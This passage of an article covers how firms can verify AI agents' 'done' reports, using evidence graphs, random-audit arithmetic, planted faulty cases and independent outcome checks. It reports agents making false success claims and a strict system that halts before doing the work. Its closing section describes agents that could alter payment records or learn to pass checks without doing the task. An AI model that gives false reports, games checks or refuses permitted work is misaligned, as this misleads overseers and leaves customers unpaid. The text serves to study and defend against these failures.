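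The model also draws links between the units and phases. Each link has one of six types, including "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report, follow the "supports" links to a file or test, and open the original record behind it.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed air-quality measurements. Its first script failed because of a missing software package, and LEDGER's graph connected the failure to the repair, the successful second run and the resulting tables. In the other, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. After its code passed the tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The final report mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

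These examples show that the system can make a session easier to follow, but not that it helps people catch false reports. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how many errors reviewers found, or how long reviewers took, with and without it. A model generates the links by interpreting the session, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they may be incomplete or wrong. A false "supports" link could make an unsupported claim look well documented, so the reviewer still has to open the underlying record.

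Even a perfect set of links can show only that a tool returned "ok", not that the tool was right. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the audited party can't prove that nothing is missing. The software around the agent, not the agent itself, should therefore keep the log. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends that each evidence claim also state its assumptions and what it doesn't establish. For the refund, the entry might read: "The tool accepted the request. This doesn't establish that the bank paid."

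Rejecting a whole answer because of one unsupported statement can be too strict. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) audited a commercial system that answers questions about databases and withholds answers with a low confidence score. One part of the score dropped to zero if the answer contained any unsupported claim, even in side comments. On a public set of questions, the system withheld 49% of its correct answers. A revised rule, based mainly on whether repeated attempts gave the same result, withheld 8.8%. Both figures depend on a language model's judgement of which answers were correct.

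### Random audits

In a random audit, a person checks the true outcome of a randomly chosen sample of reports. If a share *f* of all "done" reports is false, the chance that *n* audits find at least one false report is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Share of "done" reports that are false | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 6.6% | 44 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the refund firm, where 6.6% of reports are false, audited ten reports a day, it would probably discover the problem within five days. By then, 300 customers would be waiting for their money, compared with 1,800 if the firm noticed after 30 days.

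The same formula applies when every audit comes back clean. If 1% of reports were false, 300 audits would all come back clean only about 5% of the time. After 300 clean audits, the firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of reports are false, which would still allow about nine false reports a day. This assumes that the auditor recognises every false report. If the auditor misses a fifth of them, the limit rises to about 1.2%.

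The firm needs to find more than one false report to estimate how often reports are false. If 20 of 300 audited reports are false, the estimate is 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 10%.

Random audits can estimate how common false successes are, but they catch few of them. Forty-five audits a day would find only about three of the 60 unpaid refunds. Where a program can read the payment record, it makes more sense to check every refund automatically and save the audits for what the program can't judge, such as whether the customer was owed the money. A firm can also have staff review runs that a classifier like Advani's flags as suspicious, but it has to keep them separate from the random sample because including them would inflate the estimated rate of false successes.

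### Planted cases with known answers

A firm can estimate how often its check is wrong by running it on cases whose correct verdict is already known. For example, it could create 100 refunds in a copy of its payment system, so that no money moves. It would make 50 of them correctly and give the other 50 faults, such as a missing payment, a wrong amount, the wrong customer or a duplicate payment. If the check accepts three of the faulty refunds, its estimated false-pass rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 16%. The firm can use the 50 correct refunds to estimate how often the check rejects good work.

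Zhang and colleagues' experiments show why the faulty cases are necessary. They gave two language models six sound sets of network observations and 24 altered ones, with defects such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Both models accepted all 30 sets, so a test using only the sound sets would have made them look perfect. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24 altered sets, but Zhang and colleagues had written it for exactly the four kinds of defect in those sets, so it would probably miss others.

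Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, as they were for Mohammadi's step-by-step judge. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers, gives the same warning about its own results. All the reviewers struggled with errors of omission, and seven of the 100 errors were missed by all of them.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that developers should test a check on errors made by the same model it will check. They can collect these errors through random audits and turn each false report they find into a test case, so that the collection gradually resembles the agent's actual mistakes. They have to renew the collection after changing models, because *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' wrong answers contain fewer obvious contradictions.

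### Workflows with and without a check

In the clearest comparison, Orzechowski and colleagues reran the copying task and accepted a run only once the program had confirmed the result. If an attempt failed, the program waited longer or restarted the agent, depending on the apparent cause.

| 56 runs in each condition | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on the first attempt, within 30 seconds | 33 | 27 |
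| Succeeded after waiting or another attempt | – | 29 |
| False success reports accepted | 21 | 0 |

The check identified failures so that the software could act on them. It didn't make the agents better at the task, since fewer succeeded on the first attempt. In another 56 runs, Orzechowski and colleagues delayed the file transfer so that no agent could meet the deadline. With the check, 53 runs succeeded late and three ended with an explicit "unverified" status.

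The program accepted 109 runs, and later observations contradicted none of them. But both the program and the later observations checked only whether the file had the expected size, so a file of the right size with the wrong contents would have passed both times.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general check on 108 long computer tasks. When the agent reports that a task is finished, a fresh model receives the user's instructions and access to the saved files, but not the agent's account of its work. In one task, the check revealed that the calendar contained only 8 of 14 events. The agent fully completed 29 tasks with the check and 25 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

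The check also accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results it examined. In 38 of the 79 tasks that the agent didn't fully complete, the main cause was a wrong value or a misread instruction. The checking model tended to repeat such errors because it interpreted the same sources in the same way. Hiding the agent's account prevents the checking model from copying the agent's claims, but it can still make the same mistake. The success condition for a refund avoids this problem only if the correct amount comes from a more reliable source than a second reading by a similar model.

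A strict check can reduce false successes mainly by stopping the agent from doing any work. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) compared StateFlow with a similar system that can't report completion until its tests have run and passed. Over 1,050 runs each, the stricter system had 10 false successes, compared with StateFlow's 263, but it also had only about 80 real successes, compared with 293. (Deng's table lists 85, but that row adds up to five runs too many.) In 866 of the stricter system's runs, a preliminary check rejected the plan and the run stopped before the agent did anything.

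The share of "done" reports that were true rose from 53% to 89% (own calculation). But on the 750 runs with real software problems, the new system solved none, and all five of its completion claims were false. Deng argues that it is better for an agent to stop and admit it has not finished than to give a confident wrong answer. That is reasonable for a risky task, but an agent that never finishes the work is of no use to a firm.

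No published study appears to compare a company's real workflow with and without all the measures in the refund example. There also appears to be no controlled test of whether claim-to-evidence records help reviewers catch more false reports, or whether random audits and planted cases reduce the harm agents cause in practice. The audit arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how carefully busy staff would carry out the audits.

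### Costs and limits

An independent check takes time. If the bank needs a day to confirm a refund, the firm can't honestly tell the customer it's done until then. It can say that it has requested the refund and will confirm the payment later.

The computing cost can be small. For the two Claude models whose charges Orzechowski and colleagues recorded, the check and the repeated attempts added 5–17% to the cost of running the model. That figure excludes the cost of writing the conditions and of staff time for unresolved cases. The firm also needs timely access to a trustworthy record, which another company may be unwilling to provide.

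Some goals have no clear outcome that a program can check. For example, a program can confirm that a report exists, but not that its advice is good. Checking a database can also give the wrong answer. In an illustrative example from Venkat and Anjali, a query counts the sites in one state where an organisation stores a chemical. It returns 2, but the true number is 213, because staff stopped filling in the location column years ago. Reading the same column again would confirm the wrong answer, so someone who knows the data has to help write the success condition.

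The check itself can also be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in its own tests for coding agents, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that the built-in checks of several benchmarks accepted more than 20% of the runs that its own verifier judged to be failures. That verifier can also make mistakes, so the exact rate is uncertain.

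Agents can adapt to a check they know. Orzechowski and colleagues studied agents that make mistakes, not agents that try to evade the check. An agent that can edit the payment record can make an unpaid refund look paid, so it shouldn't have write access to anything the check reads. Even without write access, an agent can learn to pass the check without doing the work, because training rewards whatever passes. Developers who use the check to train or select agents should therefore run separate random audits and not use the results for either purpose. If the check's pass rate rises but the audits find as many false reports as before, the agents have probably learned to satisfy the check instead of doing more of the work.
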